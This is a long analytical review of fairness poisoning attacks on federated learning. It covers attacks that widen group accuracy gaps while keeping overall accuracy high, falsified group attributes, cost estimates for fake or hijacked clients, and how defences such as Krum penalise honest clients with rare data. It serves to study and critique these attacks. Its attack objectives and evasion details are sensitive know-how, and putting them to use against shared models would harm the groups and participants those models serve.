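The last column compares each rule with and without the attack. The published figures differ because they use plain FedAvg as the baseline for every rule. Measured that way, FedYogi rises 51.87 points, but 43.76 of those points were present without the attack. The researchers tuned the training settings for FedAvg and didn't retune them, which probably explains why FedYogi did so badly even without the attack. The FedAdaGrad and FedAdam results are better evidence that momentum doesn't stop the attack.

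Rance and Svoboda also tested heterogeneity by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes more and more unevenly among the clients. The attack became weaker but still opened a large gap between the favoured classes and the rest. However, Rance describes a set-up in which the attacker kept a perfectly even mix of all ten classes, while the honest clients did not. The test therefore doesn't cover an attacker, such as the drug company, that lacks the data it wants the model to fail on.

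### Results under three defences

Rance and Svoboda then ran the attack against three defences. Krum keeps the models that lie closest to one another, the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter, and weak differential privacy limits the size of each update and adds some noise. Each cell gives overall accuracy without and with the attack, followed by the change in disparity:

| Defence | Census | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
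|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 84.82% → 84.64%; −1.72 | 91.59% → 63.78%; +6.26 | 17.82% → 17.97%; −0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.83% → 84.76%; +1.82 | 91.98% → 63.11%; +6.28 | 18.08% → 17.90%; +0.19 |
| Weak differential privacy | 75.66% → 76.38%; +2.23 | 93.60% → 17.62%; +85.29 | 8.55% → 4.52%; +108.39 |

Krum and the trimmed mean stopped the attack almost completely on Census and Reddit. On CIFAR-10 they kept the change in disparity to about six points, which the paper counts as a success, but overall accuracy fell by 28 or 29 points. With Krum, the model correctly classified 73% of planes and cars and 62% of everything else, down from 95% and 91%. The attack was now lowering accuracy for both groups rather than mainly widening the gap between them, and a measure of disparity barely captures that kind of damage.

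The CIFAR-10 result surprised Rance and remains unexplained. If Krum had excluded the attacker in every round, the attack could not have lowered accuracy. Either Krum accepted the malicious model in some rounds, or the runs differed in some other way.

The small change for weak differential privacy on Census is also misleading. Without the attack, the defended model's accuracy was already down to 75.66%, and it correctly identified only 0.51% of high-earning women. The defence had already done most of the damage the attack aimed to do, so the attack could do little more. Under attack, accuracy was 76.38%, exactly what a model would get by predicting that nobody in the test set is a high earner.

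Rance searched a grid of size limits and noise levels and found no combination that worked. On CIFAR-10, the model either learnt nothing or learnt only planes and cars. Limiting the size of updates did surprisingly little. In one set-up, the limit cut almost every malicious update to less than a quarter of its length, but the attack still succeeded. The honest updates were also well above the limit, so the server shortened them too, and the attacker kept as much influence as any other client.

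These tests favoured the defences in two ways. Rance chose each defence's settings knowing which attack it would face, whereas a real server would have to guess. The attacker also made no attempt to disguise its updates, which were larger on average than the honest ones.

### Who would gain from an attack

In their 2023 preprint, Rance and Svoboda describe the drug company's motive in more detail than any other. The company owns one drug exclusively and wants the shared model to perform better on it than on its rivals' drugs. They also mention the risk that the collaboration could fall apart if the other participants found out.

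The company faces another difficulty, because every member of the group receives the global model in every round. If the model suddenly failed on most drugs, as the CIFAR-10 model did on most classes, the rivals could go back to the previous week's copy. The company benefits only if the rivals don't notice the attack, and they are unusually well placed to notice it, since each has labelled records of its own drugs and can test every new model on them.

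A rival might still fail to recognise the damage if the attack had been running from the start. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example for untargeted poisoning, in which a service provider sabotages a competitor's model so that it reaches 78–82% accuracy instead of 85%. The competitor has no benchmark showing that 85% was possible, so it assumes the lower figure is the best it can do. Similarly, a company whose drugs are chemically unusual might attribute poor predictions to the drugs.

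Women with high incomes, or patients with a certain condition, are spread over many clients, so no single client has as much reason to check how the model treats them as it would if the whole group were its own. It is also harder to say who would profit from harming them. The commercial motive is strongest when the harmed group belongs to a competitor, but that is also when someone is most likely to be checking for harm.

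### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that poisoning researchers have assumed far too many malicious clients. In published attacks, up to 25% of clients are malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard app, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic limit for an attacker who can only corrupt the training data, and 0.01% for one who controls the updates themselves, as the update prediction attack requires.

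Much of their case is about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, rent a network of hijacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The code would have to avoid malware scanners, and the attacker would have to pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A team that could do all this would earn more from stealing passwords or from bank fraud. An insider who could reach a tenth of all users could probably reach the server too, and so would not need to pose as a client. The limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements.

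With these shares, attacks did limited damage even when the server simply averaged the updates. In simulations with thousands of clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round, an attacker controlling 0.01% of all clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a set of shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results. The losses were small mainly because the server picked no malicious clients in most rounds. A simple limit on the size of updates kept the loss below one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

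The way Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage favours this conclusion. They compare the model's highest accuracy in any round with and without the attack, so a model that the attacker ruined after its best round would count as undamaged. This measure suits a server that tests every version and keeps the best, but not one that always uses the latest. They also tested only untargeted attacks. A loss of one percentage point in overall accuracy could still be a large loss for a group that makes up 4% of the data.

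Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, accept that nobody can take over a large share of genuine clients among millions, so their attacker registers fake ones. These send large updates that pull the global model towards a bad model chosen in advance. Cao and Gong aimed at general damage, but in principle the attacker could choose a model that fails a single group. Shejwalkar and colleagues had set fake clients aside, assuming that production systems keep them out. They write that a company that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning.

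*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a hijacked one at $100. In a simulated network with about 3,400 clients and a limit on update size, adding 179 fakes lowered accuracy by 1.44 points for $179. Hijacking 170 genuine clients lowered it by 3.03 points for $17,000. But for $1,458 an attacker could add enough fakes to make up 30% of the network, and accuracy then fell by 17 points. Fakes therefore do far more damage per dollar, provided that the server lets them in. The number needed grows with the network, and a 5% share alongside a billion honest phones would take about 53 million fakes and $53 million.

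Researchers still disagree about what share of malicious clients is worth testing. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats up to 5% of clients as practical for data poisoning, 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, and still finds a negligible effect. *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%, including in a network of 10,000 clients. Its lowest share is 100 times the proposed limit for an attacker that controls updates.

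*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) re-ran a range of poisoning attacks under more practical conditions and found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. It attributes the distortion to three kinds of assumption: how often attackers take part, how similar the clients are, and how researchers measure success. It also argues that tests should report how stable the effect is over time and how much the attack reduces general accuracy, as well as whether it succeeds in the final round. The main tests of the update prediction attack favour the attacker on the first two assumptions, with an attacker in every round and the same mix of data on every client.

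### A consortium and a phone network

The table compares the experiments with two kinds of deployment. The last row assumes that the server picks 5,000 of a billion phones each round and that the attacker is at the 0.01% limit.

| Setting | Malicious clients | Share of all clients | Rounds with a malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census and CIFAR-10 tests | 1 of 10 | 10% | All |
| Reddit test | 1 of 10,000 | 0.01% | All |
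| Consortium of ten companies | 1 of 10 | 10% | All |
| Phone network | 100,000 of a billion | 0.01% | About 39% |

The Reddit test resembles a phone network, and its attacker has exactly the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the maximum. But the software always selected the attacker, as Rance explains. If the server had picked 100 of the 10,000 clients at random, the attacker would have taken part in one round out of 100 on average, and would have had a 37% chance of never taking part in 100 rounds. To be present in 99% of rounds in the phone network above, an attacker would need about 920,000 phones. At $25 each, the phones alone would cost $23 million.

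A small share protects a phone network only if the server also limits the size of updates. With a plain average, one phone among 5,000 could multiply its update by 5,000 and replace the model for that round. With a limit, it has a five-thousandth of the influence. A member of a ten-company consortium keeps a tenth, whatever the limit. This difference helps to explain why limiting updates was enough for Shejwalkar and colleagues but failed in the ten-client tests. (It failed on Reddit as well, where the attacker was one of 100 in each round. That is harder to account for, unless the limit was a loose one.)

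The tests with ten clients therefore resemble a consortium. Kasyap and colleagues also assume one malicious participant in ten, in an attack that leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention banks, hospitals and insurers as typical consortium members, and they list WeBank, which uses federated learning to predict credit risk, as a production user.

They nevertheless call attacks on updates impractical in a consortium, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to break into a large company and stay there unnoticed, or several members would have to conspire and risk being sued. This is a good argument that outsiders are unlikely to succeed. It is weaker for a member that decides to cheat, because that member can carry out the update prediction attack alone by sending false parameters from its own computers.

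The contract is the only remaining deterrent, and its strength depends on whether the other participants could prove an attack. An attack like the one on CIFAR-10 would at least prompt an investigation, and the malicious updates would stand out by their size if the server had kept them. In the Census test, the only sign in the overall figures was a drop of three points.

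## Attacks that widen group gaps while overall accuracy stays high

An attacker who uses the update prediction attack doesn't try to protect overall accuracy. In other fairness attacks, the malicious client tries to keep overall accuracy high, so monitoring only that number gives no sign of an attack. *PFATTACK* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines its attack as one that undermines fairness while maintaining or even raising accuracy. Most of these attacks target yes-or-no decisions. Researchers usually measure the attacks' success by the demographic parity difference (the parity gap) or the equal opportunity difference, and rarely report each group's accuracy.

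### Rewarding unfairness during training

An honest client looks for parameters $w$ that make its loss $l(w)$ small. In the attack that Kasyap and colleagues published in October 2025, the malicious client minimises a different quantity,

$$l(w)-\lambda M(w),$$

where $M$ is a fairness measure, such as the parity gap, and $\lambda$ is a number that the attacker chooses. Because of the minus sign, a model scores better if it is less fair. With $\lambda=0$ the client is honest, and with a very large $\lambda$ it sacrifices accuracy for a wider gap.

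Suppose the client must choose between a model with a loss of 0.40 and a parity gap of 0.10, and another with a loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.40. If $\lambda=0.1$, their scores are 0.39 and 0.41, so the client picks the fairer model. If $\lambda=1$, their scores are 0.30 and 0.05, so it picks the less fair one. The choice changes at $\lambda=0.05/0.30$, or about 0.17.

This attacker doesn't predict what the honest clients will send. It trains on the altered objective and submits the result. Kasyap and colleagues tested it with ten clients over 50 rounds and averaged ten runs. These are some of the results on the Adult income data, with accuracy first and the parity gap second:

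| Rule and division of the data | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, random | 70.8%; 0.371 | 72.4%; 0.443 | 71.3%; 0.498 |
| Krum, random | 67.0%; 0.267 | 72.6%; 0.383 | 71.7%; 0.389 |
| Trimmed mean, random | 71.7%; 0.375 | 71.9%; 0.414 | 71.7%; 0.432 |
| FedAvg, by attribute | 72.3%; 0.314 | 59.6%; 0.591 | 50.3%; 0.986 |
| Krum, by attribute | 74.6%; 0.328 | 64.4%; 0.403 | 48.2%; 0.987 |
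| Trimmed mean, by attribute | 76.4%; 0.339 | 67.8%; 0.420 | 51.0%; 0.976 |

When the researchers divided the data at random, one malicious client widened the gap under FedAvg by 7.2 percentage points and two widened it by 12.7, with no loss of accuracy.

The result for Krum is harder to interpret. Krum keeps only one client's model per round, and Kasyap and colleagues say elsewhere that it does not choose their attacker's model. If so, the attack can't have caused the increase from 0.267 to 0.383. Accuracy also rose by 5.6 points, which nobody would expect an attack to cause. Perhaps Krum did choose the malicious model in some rounds, or perhaps its results vary a lot from run to run. The paper gives averages without any measure of spread.

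A comparison in the same paper also suggests large random variation. The researchers ran DYN-OPT, an attack meant to lower accuracy, under seven combination rules. Accuracy was higher with the attack than without it under four of them, including the trimmed mean, where it was 75.5% instead of 71.7%. Under Krum, DYN-OPT widened the parity gap to 0.408, more than the fairness attack did.

### The figure of 90%

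Kasyap and colleagues say their attack increases bias by "up to 90%". This figure comes from the KDD dataset, where one malicious client raised the parity gap from 0.001 to 0.010 even though the server used FairTrade, a fairness-aware defence.

The 90% figure is the increase divided by the value after the attack (0.009/0.010). An increase calculated this way can never reach 100%. Relative to the original gap, the increase is 900%, but it is less than one percentage point. The same method gives 16.25% for the rise from 0.371 to 0.443, which is 19.4% of the original gap. Trivedi and colleagues repeat the 90% figure and two others from the paper without recalculating them.

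Absolute figures give a clearer picture. These are for FedAvg with randomly divided data, with no, one and two malicious clients. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that always gives the more common answer, worked out from the class ratios in the paper:

| Dataset | Parity gap | Accuracy | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.371 → 0.443 → 0.498 | 70.8% → 72.4% → 71.3% | 75.0% |
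| Law | 0.003 → 0.042 → 0.077 | 83.2% → 82.4% → 82.3% | 77.8% |
| Default | 0.108 → 0.129 → 0.201 | 62.2% → 63.0% → 64.9% | 77.9% |
| Bank | 0.099 → 0.108 → 0.135 | 83.0% → 82.9% → 82.8% | 88.7% |
| KDD | 0.150 → 0.186 → 0.193 | 90.8% → 88.1% → 89.1% | 93.8% |

The gap widened on every dataset, by between 0.9 and 7.2 points with one malicious client. But Law was the only dataset where the original model was more accurate than one that ignores its input. The other models may still be useful, since a model that finds more of the rare positive cases often makes more mistakes overall. Still, these results don't show that the attack could go undetected in a good model.

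Kasyap and colleagues mention runs with 50 clients but report no figures for them, so these results cover only cases where 10% or 20% of clients are malicious.

### When accuracy does collapse

In a second set of tests on Adult, the researchers split the records among clients by an attribute, to imitate banks that serve different populations. The parity gap under FedAvg rose from 0.314 to 0.591 with one malicious client and to 0.986 with two, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.6% and then to 50.3%, which the server's operator would notice at once.

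A gap of 0.986 means the model predicts the positive outcome for nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. If the groups are men and women, with the group sizes used earlier for the Census attack, a model that predicted the positive outcome for every man and no woman would be right 49.7% of the time, and one that did the opposite would be right 50.3% of the time. The published accuracy fits a model that has learnt little except to distinguish men from women.

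The attack probably did more harm here because fewer honest clients held data that could correct it. The robust rules in the table gave some protection against one malicious client but almost none against two.

### Testing the malicious model itself

Kasyap and colleagues report the accuracy of the combined model, in which nine honest clients dilute the effect of one malicious client. A server can also test each submission separately. Trivedi and colleagues measured how much accuracy the attacker's own model loses, using an objective of the same form. Their measure of unfairness was the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities of a positive answer. They used three clients and compared each attack with an attack-free run on the same data:

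| Weight on unfairness | Taiwan Credit: accuracy change (points) | Taiwan Credit: equal opportunity difference | Adult: accuracy change (points) | Adult: equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.527 | 5.7 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 18.3 | 0.626 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.567 | 23.8 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0.692 | 20.1 | 0.387 |

On the Taiwan Credit data, which covers credit card defaults, the attacker's model was nearly as accurate as an honest one until the weight reached 2. On Adult, even the weakest attack changed accuracy by almost six points. How hard such an attack is to notice therefore depends on the data and on whether the server tests individual models or only their average.

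The attack that was hardest to notice may also have done little harm. With a weight of 0.5, the malicious model on Taiwan Credit had an equal opportunity difference of 0.550. This is slightly above the range for honest clients' models in the study's main poisoning test on the same dataset, where they averaged between 0.41 and 0.54, depending on the combination rule.

On the Adult dataset, increasing the weight eventually reduced the equal opportunity difference. The attacker was widening the gap between the groups' predicted probabilities across all their members, whereas the equal opportunity difference covers only decisions about people whose true label is positive.

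### EAB-FL, an earlier attack

In EAB-FL (2024), Meerza and Liu tried to make a model unfair while keeping its accuracy high. They reasoned that a large neural network has parts that contribute little to its predictions for the favoured group. If the attacker mostly changes those parts, it can make predictions worse for another group while those for the favoured group stay about the same. The malicious client needs no false records because it trains on genuine examples from the favoured group that tend to make the model worse for the other group.

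The main test used CelebA photographs and a model that predicts whether the person is smiling. Under FedAvg, the attack raised the equal opportunity difference between men and women from 0.23 to 0.41, while accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. The attack had a similar effect on the Adult dataset, where the difference between racial groups rose from 0.25 to 0.41 and accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

The paper is inconsistent about how many malicious clients the CelebA result required. In the results table, each participating client has a 10% chance of being malicious, but in the text the same result is given for a 30% chance. The system had 100 clients and picked 30 each round, so the attacker controlled an average of either three or nine participants per round. The attack would be much more efficient if it needed only three.

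General poisoning attacks had a very different effect on CelebA. Meerza and Liu tested five of them, and accuracy fell to between 49% and 55%, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The equal opportunity difference was between 0.24 and 0.32, not far above the 0.23 of the clean model. In the same comparison, EAB-FL reached 0.45 with 83% accuracy. (These figures differ from the main result, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

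EAB-FL could not keep widening the gap without lowering accuracy enough to be noticed. When the attacker trained on a larger set of harmful examples, the equal opportunity difference rose only from 0.41 to 0.47, while accuracy dropped from 88% to 76%.

Meerza and Liu also tested how long the damage lasts. They made every participant malicious for a single round, then let honest training continue. The equal opportunity difference stayed high for many rounds, which is some evidence that damage in rarely used parts of a network fades slowly. But an attacker who controls every participant in a round is far stronger than one who controls a tenth of them.

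Kasyap and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their own set-up. With one malicious client out of ten and randomly divided data, the parity gap on Adult was 0.371 under EAB-FL, the same as with no attack. Meerza and Liu had given each participant a 20% chance of being malicious on this dataset, compared groups by race and divided the data unevenly. Any of these choices could account for the difference. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival attack carefully than their own.

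### Falsifying the recorded group

Many fair learning systems use a sensitive attribute, such as each person's recorded sex or race, to measure and correct unfairness, and an attacker can falsify that record. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (2022) studied this on a single dataset, before anyone had extended it to federated learning. The attacker wants a learner with a fairness constraint to choose a particular unfair model. If the learner would have chosen that model without the constraint, flipping the sensitive attribute can achieve this with the fewest changes to the data.

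Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The attacker records ten of the approved men as women and ten of the rejected women as men. In the altered records, the model approves 40 of 100 people in each group. It would therefore meet a learner's requirement of equal approval rates, although the true gap is still 20 points.

In federated learning, a malicious client can change the attribute that records each person's group, such as race, in its own data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, tested a simple version in which malicious clients reverse this attribute for everyone in their data. The system had 100 clients and picked 20 per round, of which 20% were malicious. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend, the equal opportunity difference between African-American defendants and others rose from 0.152 to 0.409 under FedAvg with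 unevenly divided data. Accuracy fell only from 65.50% to 64.87%.

On the Adult dataset, with data divided evenly, the equal opportunity difference rose from 0.018 to 0.216, while the parity gap rose only from 0.104 to 0.121. A server that monitored the parity gap would have missed most of the harm.

Reversing the group in every record changes the direction of the client's own gap but not its size, so it isn't obvious why the attack works. Li and colleagues had every client correct for unfairness by giving some records more weight in training. A record's weight depends on how common its combination of group and outcome is, so reversing all the groups leaves every weight unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the model receives the attribute as an input. Honest clients might train it to use a person's race to compensate for other unfair patterns, and the malicious clients would then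 train it to compensate in the wrong direction.

The same paper introduces the dual-facet attack, which combines reversed attributes with distorted updates that lower accuracy. In the synchronous version, every malicious client does both. In the split version, some malicious clients reverse attributes and others distort their updates.

Against plain FedAvg, this attack lowered accuracy but did not worsen measured fairness. On COMPAS with unevenly divided data, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.0% in the synchronous version and 54.6% in the split version. The equal opportunity difference also fell, from 0.152 to 0.019 and 0.034 respectively. Li and colleagues warn that a failed model can look fair, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups. They therefore count a fairness result only if accuracy is above 60% on COMPAS or 80% on Adult.

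When the server used the median of the clients' values for each parameter, accuracy held up and the attack widened the gap. On the same data, the split version raised the equal opportunity difference from 0.194 to 0.258. But distorted updates alone raised it to 0.262 and reversed attributes alone reduced it to 0.139, so combining them had no advantage over distorted updates alone. With evenly divided data, the split version reached 0.211, compared with 0.186 for distorted updates and 0.165 for reversed attributes.

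### Does a wider parity gap mean lower accuracy for the group?

A fairness attack in Rance and Svoboda's sense lowers accuracy on some part of the data. The attacks in this section widen gaps in who gets the positive answer, and neither Kasyap and colleagues nor Meerza and Liu report accuracy for each group. An invented example shows that the two effects can come apart. A lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and an attack changes its decisions about group 1:

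| | Group 0 | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Get the loan | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 86 |

The parity gap rises from 20 to 40 points, but accuracy for group 1 also rises, from 80% to 86%. Most people in the group would not repay, so a model that refuses more of them is right more often. The attack still does harm, because the model refuses seven more people who would have repaid, and the equal opportunity difference rises from 0.05 to 0.40.

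The collapsed Adult model may be an extreme case. If it gave every man a positive prediction and every woman a negative one, its accuracy would be 30% for men and 89% for women. Measured by accuracy, men would be the harmed group, even though no woman would get a positive prediction.

The parity gap can even widen because a model has improved for everyone. Let $\pi$ be the share of a group with the positive outcome, $t$ the rate at which the model recognises true positives and $f$ the rate at which it wrongly gives the positive answer to others. The share of the group that gets the positive answer is $\pi t+(1-\pi)f$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the parity gap is

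$$|\pi_0-\pi_1|\cdot|t-f|.$$

This is a simple case of an equation that *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) uses to show that common definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of the other would repay. A poor model with $t=0.6$ and $f=0.4$ is correct for 60% of each group and has a parity gap of 6 points. Improving the model to $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ raises accuracy to 90% in each group but widens the gap to 24 points.

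Accuracy can also differ between groups when $t$ and $f$ do not. Accuracy in a group is $\pi t+(1-\pi)(1-f)$, so the accuracy disparity is then $|\pi_0-\pi_1|\cdot|t+f-1|$, which *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) calls the base-rate floor. With the same two groups, $t=0.6$ and $f=0.1$, accuracy is 75% in one and 84% in the other. (The paper describes a model with $t+f=1$ as no better than random. In fact such a model is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, and may be very good at both.)

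*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a model has no parity gap, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. In the loan example, that difference is 30 points. An attacker who undid a correction for parity could therefore widen the gap while raising accuracy.

A step in their proof also limits how far an attacker can go. In each group, the share that gets the positive answer can differ from the true share by no more than the group's error rate. The parity gap is therefore at most

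$$|\pi_0-\pi_1|+e_0+e_1,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the error rates. If the groups are equally large and the model is 90% accurate overall, the two error rates add up to 20 points, and the parity gap can exceed the true difference by no more than that. A less accurate model leaves the attacker more room, because it can change who suffers the existing errors without adding to their number. The models that Kasyap and colleagues attacked on Adult were wrong almost 30% of the time.

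The same limit casts doubt on one detail of the EAB-FL results. Meerza and Liu report that the parity measure on CelebA reached 0.43, and they define it as the difference between one group's predicted smiling rate and the overall rate. If half the photographs showed men, the gap between men and women would be 0.86. With 88% accuracy, this would be possible only if the true smiling rates of men and women differed by at least 0.62. Meerza and Liu more likely measured the gap between the two groups.

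The need to keep overall accuracy high hardly limits an attack on a small group, because errors on that group have little effect on overall accuracy. If a group makes up 10% of the data, a model could misclassify everyone in it and still be 90% accurate overall, provided it classified everyone else correctly.

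## How defences that reject unusual updates harm clients with rare data

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model serves small groups, but a server can also examine the updates that clients send. Most defences are based on the assumption that malicious updates differ greatly from honest ones, so they discard or shrink unusual updates. An honest client with rare data also sends unusual updates, so the model can fail to learn patterns found only in that client's data. Krum, the trimmed mean and weak differential privacy, the three defences that Rance and Svoboda tested, all carry this risk.

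### How the three defences work

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps one client's update per round. Suppose $m$ clients take part and the server wants to tolerate $f$ attackers. The server then does the following:

1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $m-f-2$ nearest others. The sum is the update's score.
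3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose six honest hospitals take part and the server sets $f=1$, so each score covers three neighbours. Hospital F treats a rare condition. For one parameter, the hospitals send these changes:

| Hospital | Change | Three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.11 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.09 |
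| D | 1.3 | 1.1, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.17 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.45 |
| F | 3.0 | 1.5, 1.3, 1.1 | 8.75 |

Krum returns hospital C's value, 1.1, whereas the plain average is 1.47. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps five here, the result is 1.16, which still excludes hospital F's update.

Krum requires at least $2f+3$ clients, so there are too few malicious updates to fill one another's lists of nearest neighbours. A malicious update can therefore score well only by staying close to honest ones. The same requirement also disadvantages honest minorities, even fairly large ones. Suppose 20 of 100 clients hold an uncommon kind of data, clients of the same kind send nearly identical updates, and $f=10$. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 88 nearest neighbours. A minority client has only 19 similar neighbours, so the other 69 are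 distant, while a majority client has only nine distant neighbours, so Krum will always pick from the majority.

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, drops the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest, and averages the rest. In the example it drops 0.9 and 3.0 and returns 1.23. A client with rare data can therefore lose its influence on some parameters and keep it on others.

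Weak differential privacy doesn't reject anyone. Full differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the result, by limiting the size of each contribution and adding random noise. The weak version uses the same two steps with less noise. The server shortens any update $u_i$ that is longer than a limit $S$,

$$u_i \;\to\; u_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\Big),$$

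and adds a little noise. With a limit of 1.5, only hospital F's change shrinks, to 1.5, and the average before noise is 1.22. The noise is also a bigger problem for rare data. If one client in 1,000 needs to change a certain parameter, it can move the average by at most a thousandth of the limit, but the noise on that parameter is as large as on any other.

### Fair aggregation gives the same clients more weight

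Methods for training fair models usually do the opposite of these defences. Rance and Svoboda discuss two of them. Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019, looks for the model that does best under the least favourable weighting of the clients:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_i \lambda_i F_i(w),$$

where $F_i$ is client $i$'s loss and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. If any weighting is allowed, all the weight goes to the client with the highest loss.

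The other method is q-FFL, the training objective with which Li and colleagues reduced the variance in accuracy between devices. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, write it as

$$\min_w\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{F_i(w)^{q+1}}{q+1}.$$

The gradient of the q-FFL objective is the average of $F_i^q\,\nabla F_i$ across clients, so each client's update is weighted by its loss raised to the power $q$. Suppose five clients have a loss of 0.2 and a sixth, with rare data, has a loss of 1.0. Krum would probably give the sixth client no weight, whereas q-FFL gives it 17% of the total weight when $q=0$, 50% when $q=1$ and 83% when $q=2$.

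A server can't get both benefits by running one method after the other. If it rejects the sixth client's update first, it can't then give that update more weight. If the clients apply the weights themselves before sending their updates, as in some versions of q-FFL, with $q=1$ the sixth client's update becomes five times longer relative to the others and looks even more suspicious. Sun and colleagues point out that the server can't tell from the length of such an update whether the client had a high loss or scaled its update up.

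Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, tested q-FFL together with the trimmed mean. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among ten clients, two of which had random false labels. With q-FFL alone, accuracy for the worst-served honest client was 46.3%. With the trimmed mean added, it was 0.49%, and average accuracy for honest clients fell from 60.6% to 32.7%. Even plain FedAvg did far better, with 37.6% for the worst-served client. (Without an attack, q-FFL had exactly the same results with and without the trimmed mean, so the researchers probably trimmed nothing in those runs. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what the defence costs when everyone is honest.)

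### A client that alone holds one kind of input

Rance and Svoboda built a very small example in which every client is honest. The model receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and should return their logical OR, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Six clients hold the data:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Clients 1 to 5 | [0,0] → 0 | [1,0] → 1 |
| Client 6 | [0,0] → 0 | [0,1] → 1 |

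Each client's data are split evenly between its two examples, so the rare input [0,1] makes up a twelfth of all the data. (The paper's caption and text disagree about which of the two inputs is rare. Here it is always [0,1].)

Without a defence, a small neural network learned to answer correctly for all six clients. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy on client 6's data fell from 100% to 50%, because the model got [0,1] wrong. Accuracy for the other five clients stayed at 100%, and overall accuracy was still 92%.

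Rance explains that a model trained on the first five clients' data performs poorly for client 6, which then sends a larger update to correct the errors. The defence ignores the update because of its size, so the errors remain and client 6 sends another large update in the next round.

The trimmed mean's failure also follows from how such a network learns. The second input is always 0 in the first five clients' data, so their training never changes the weights attached to it. For each of those weights, the server receives a zero from each of these five clients and another number from client 6. It drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives zero, so the model never learns anything about the second input. A plain average would keep a sixth of client 6's change in every round, which is enough to learn from.

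The server removed a client although there were no attackers. Rance and Svoboda defend this setup on the grounds that a real server doesn't know how many attackers there are. With the trimmed mean, the server could have avoided the harm by trimming nothing, but then it would have had no defence. Krum discards all but one update, whatever value of $f$ the server chooses.

### Why no detector can get both cases right

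Rance and Svoboda use the same example to argue that the problem isn't specific to these two rules. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The server sees the clients' updates but not their data or how they trained.
2. A detector's decision depends only on what the server sees.
3. The same set of updates can come from six honest clients in one task and from five honest clients and an attacker in another.
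4. The server has no other information about which task is the right one.

For the third premise, compare OR with the task "return the first input". Both tasks give 0 for [0,0] and 1 for [1,0], so the first five clients hold the same correct data in either case. The right answer for [0,1] is 1 under OR but 0 under the second task. A client that trains on [0,1] → 1 is therefore honest in the first task and is teaching the model a false answer in the second. (The paper describes the second task as returning the second input, but with [0,1] as the rare input that would make client 6 honest in both.)

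The server receives the same updates in both tasks, so by the second premise it must treat client 6 the same way in both. If the server accepts client 6's update, it lets an attack through in the second task, and if it rejects it, it excludes an honest client in the first.

Making the detector's decision partly random doesn't solve this problem. If the detector accepts client 6 with probability $p$, it rejects the honest client with probability $1-p$ and accepts the attacker with probability $p$, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. Watching the client over many rounds doesn't help either, because the attacker can train normally on its false label, and every update it sends then matches what an honest client 6 would send in the other task.

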